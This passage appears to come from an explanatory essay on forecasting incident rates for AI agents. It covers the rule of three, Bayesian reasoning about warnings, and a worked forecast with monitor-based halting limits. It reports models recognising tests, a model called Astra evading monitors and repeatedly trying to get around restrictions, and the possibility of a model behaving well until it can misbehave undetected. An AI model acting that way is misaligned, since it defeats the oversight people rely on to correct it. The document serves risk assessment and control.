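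Models can also recognise most tests. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort sessions, it labelled at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Good behaviour in real use is therefore less likely to occur only because the model has classified the session as a test.

Gradual growth also limits how many failures can follow a clean record. After a stage with no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three failures in another stage of the same size. The bound rises to six if the next stage is twice as large, and to 300 if it is a hundred times as large. A company that expands in small steps can therefore stop after a few failures.

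Sceptics reply that ordinary use contains almost none of the situations in which a catastrophe could happen. An agent that drafts letters can't shut down a power grid, however badly it behaves, so ten million such sessions add nothing to the count of sessions in which one could happen. If that count is zero, the rule of three gives no upper limit on the rate of catastrophes.

A capable model might also behave well until it could misbehave successfully. According to Transformer, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra often recognised its tests, and Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment. OpenAI itself found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to, and cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability.

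Defenders of gradual release answer that smaller failures may precede catastrophes. OpenAI called the Hugging Face hack a "warning shot" and tightened its safeguards afterwards. The critic in thezvi accepts that such warnings are valuable if a company uses them to fix the underlying cause, but calls patching each symptom while the model keeps trying to get around its restrictions "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI reported that its new safeguards caught considerably more of the earlier misbehaviour and that the cases they missed were minor. This shows better control of the model, but it doesn't show that the model had stopped trying to get around its restrictions.

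Much of the disagreement comes down to how likely a dangerous model is to give a visible warning during ordinary use. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model has a 1% chance of producing a false warning. Bayes' rule then gives:

| Chance that a dangerous model gives a warning | Chance it is dangerous after no warning | Chance it is dangerous after a warning |
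|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 91% |
| 30% | 7% | 77% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% |

Advocates of gradual deployment assume something like the top row, and sceptics assume something like the bottom row. Nobody has measured the number in the first column, and it may fall as models get better at avoiding monitors. In the middle row, a warning is strong evidence of danger, but a clean record is only weak evidence of safety. This is a good reason to release gradually and stop when warnings appear, but a clean record so far is a poor reason to give an agent dangerous access.

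### A worked forecast

An imaginary office agent reads email, edits files and makes payments. Its pilot covered 10 million sessions, and the company plans a billion over the next year.

The company first defines the event as an action by the agent that its user had not allowed, as confirmed by a human reviewer. Deliberate misuse and sessions where several agents work together need their own forecasts, because attackers adapt and agents copy one another.

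Next it measures exposure in sessions, each of which is one request, from the user's first message until the agent stops. In the pilot, the monitor and reviewers found 20 events. The company had also staged 100 violations to test the monitor, which caught 80. Correcting for the missed events gives 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25 events, or 2.5 per million sessions.

For a base rate, the company turns to its previous agent, which had 4 events per million over 100 million sessions, corrected in the same way. That agent ran on a different model, so each of its sessions gets a weight of only 0.05. They then count as 5 million sessions with 20 events, and the combined rate is:

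(25 + 20) ÷ (10 million + 5 million) = 3 per million

The company will probably replace the model during the year. In OpenAI's data, 25 of 27 rates changed by less than fourfold, so the forecast allows for a fourfold change in either direction. Those rates describe chat responses, so they are an imperfect guide to agents, but using them is better than assuming no change.

The events may also have come in clusters. If the overdispersion factor is 5, the standard error grows by √5. With 20 pilot events and 20 borrowed ones, this gives a factor of about two in either direction. On a logarithmic scale, independent sources of error combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

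clustered counts: 1.96 × √(5 ÷ 40) = 0.69

version change: ln 4 = 1.39

combined: √(0.69² + 1.39²) = 1.55, and e^1.55 = 4.7

| Step | Forecast for a billion sessions | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot events as counted | 2,000 | 1,200 to 3,100 |
| Corrected for missed events | 2,500 | 1,500 to 3,900 |
| Combined with the previous agent | 3,000 | 2,200 to 4,100 |
| Widened for version change | 3,000 | 720 to 12,000 |
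| Widened for clustering | 3,000 | 640 to 14,000 |

Most of the final range comes from the version change. Even if the company knew the current rate exactly, the range would still be 750 to 12,000, so a longer pilot would help less than measuring how each update changes the rate.

The company can also use the forecast to set a limit for halting the expansion. If the next stage covers 20 million sessions, the company should expect about 60 events and no more than about 280. The monitor would catch about 225 of those 280, so the company should halt the expansion if the monitor catches more than 225. It should publish this limit before the stage begins so that it can't change it afterwards.

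Severe harm needs a separate calculation. Suppose the company defines it as a loss of at least $1 million, and the pilot had none. Only sessions in which the agent could have caused such a loss should count as exposure. If those were 1% of the pilot, there were 100,000 of them, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 30 severe events per million such sessions. If the share is still 1% next year, there would be 10 million such sessions and up to 300 severe events, as in the opening calculation. If the company instead gives the agent that level of access in 10% of sessions, the limit rises to 3,000.

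The company can reduce the risk directly by capping payments or requiring a person to approve large ones. For harms that no pilot session could have caused, the pilot provides no basis for estimating a rate. The company should leave that line of the forecast blank and use tests of the model's capabilities and safeguards to decide what access to allow.
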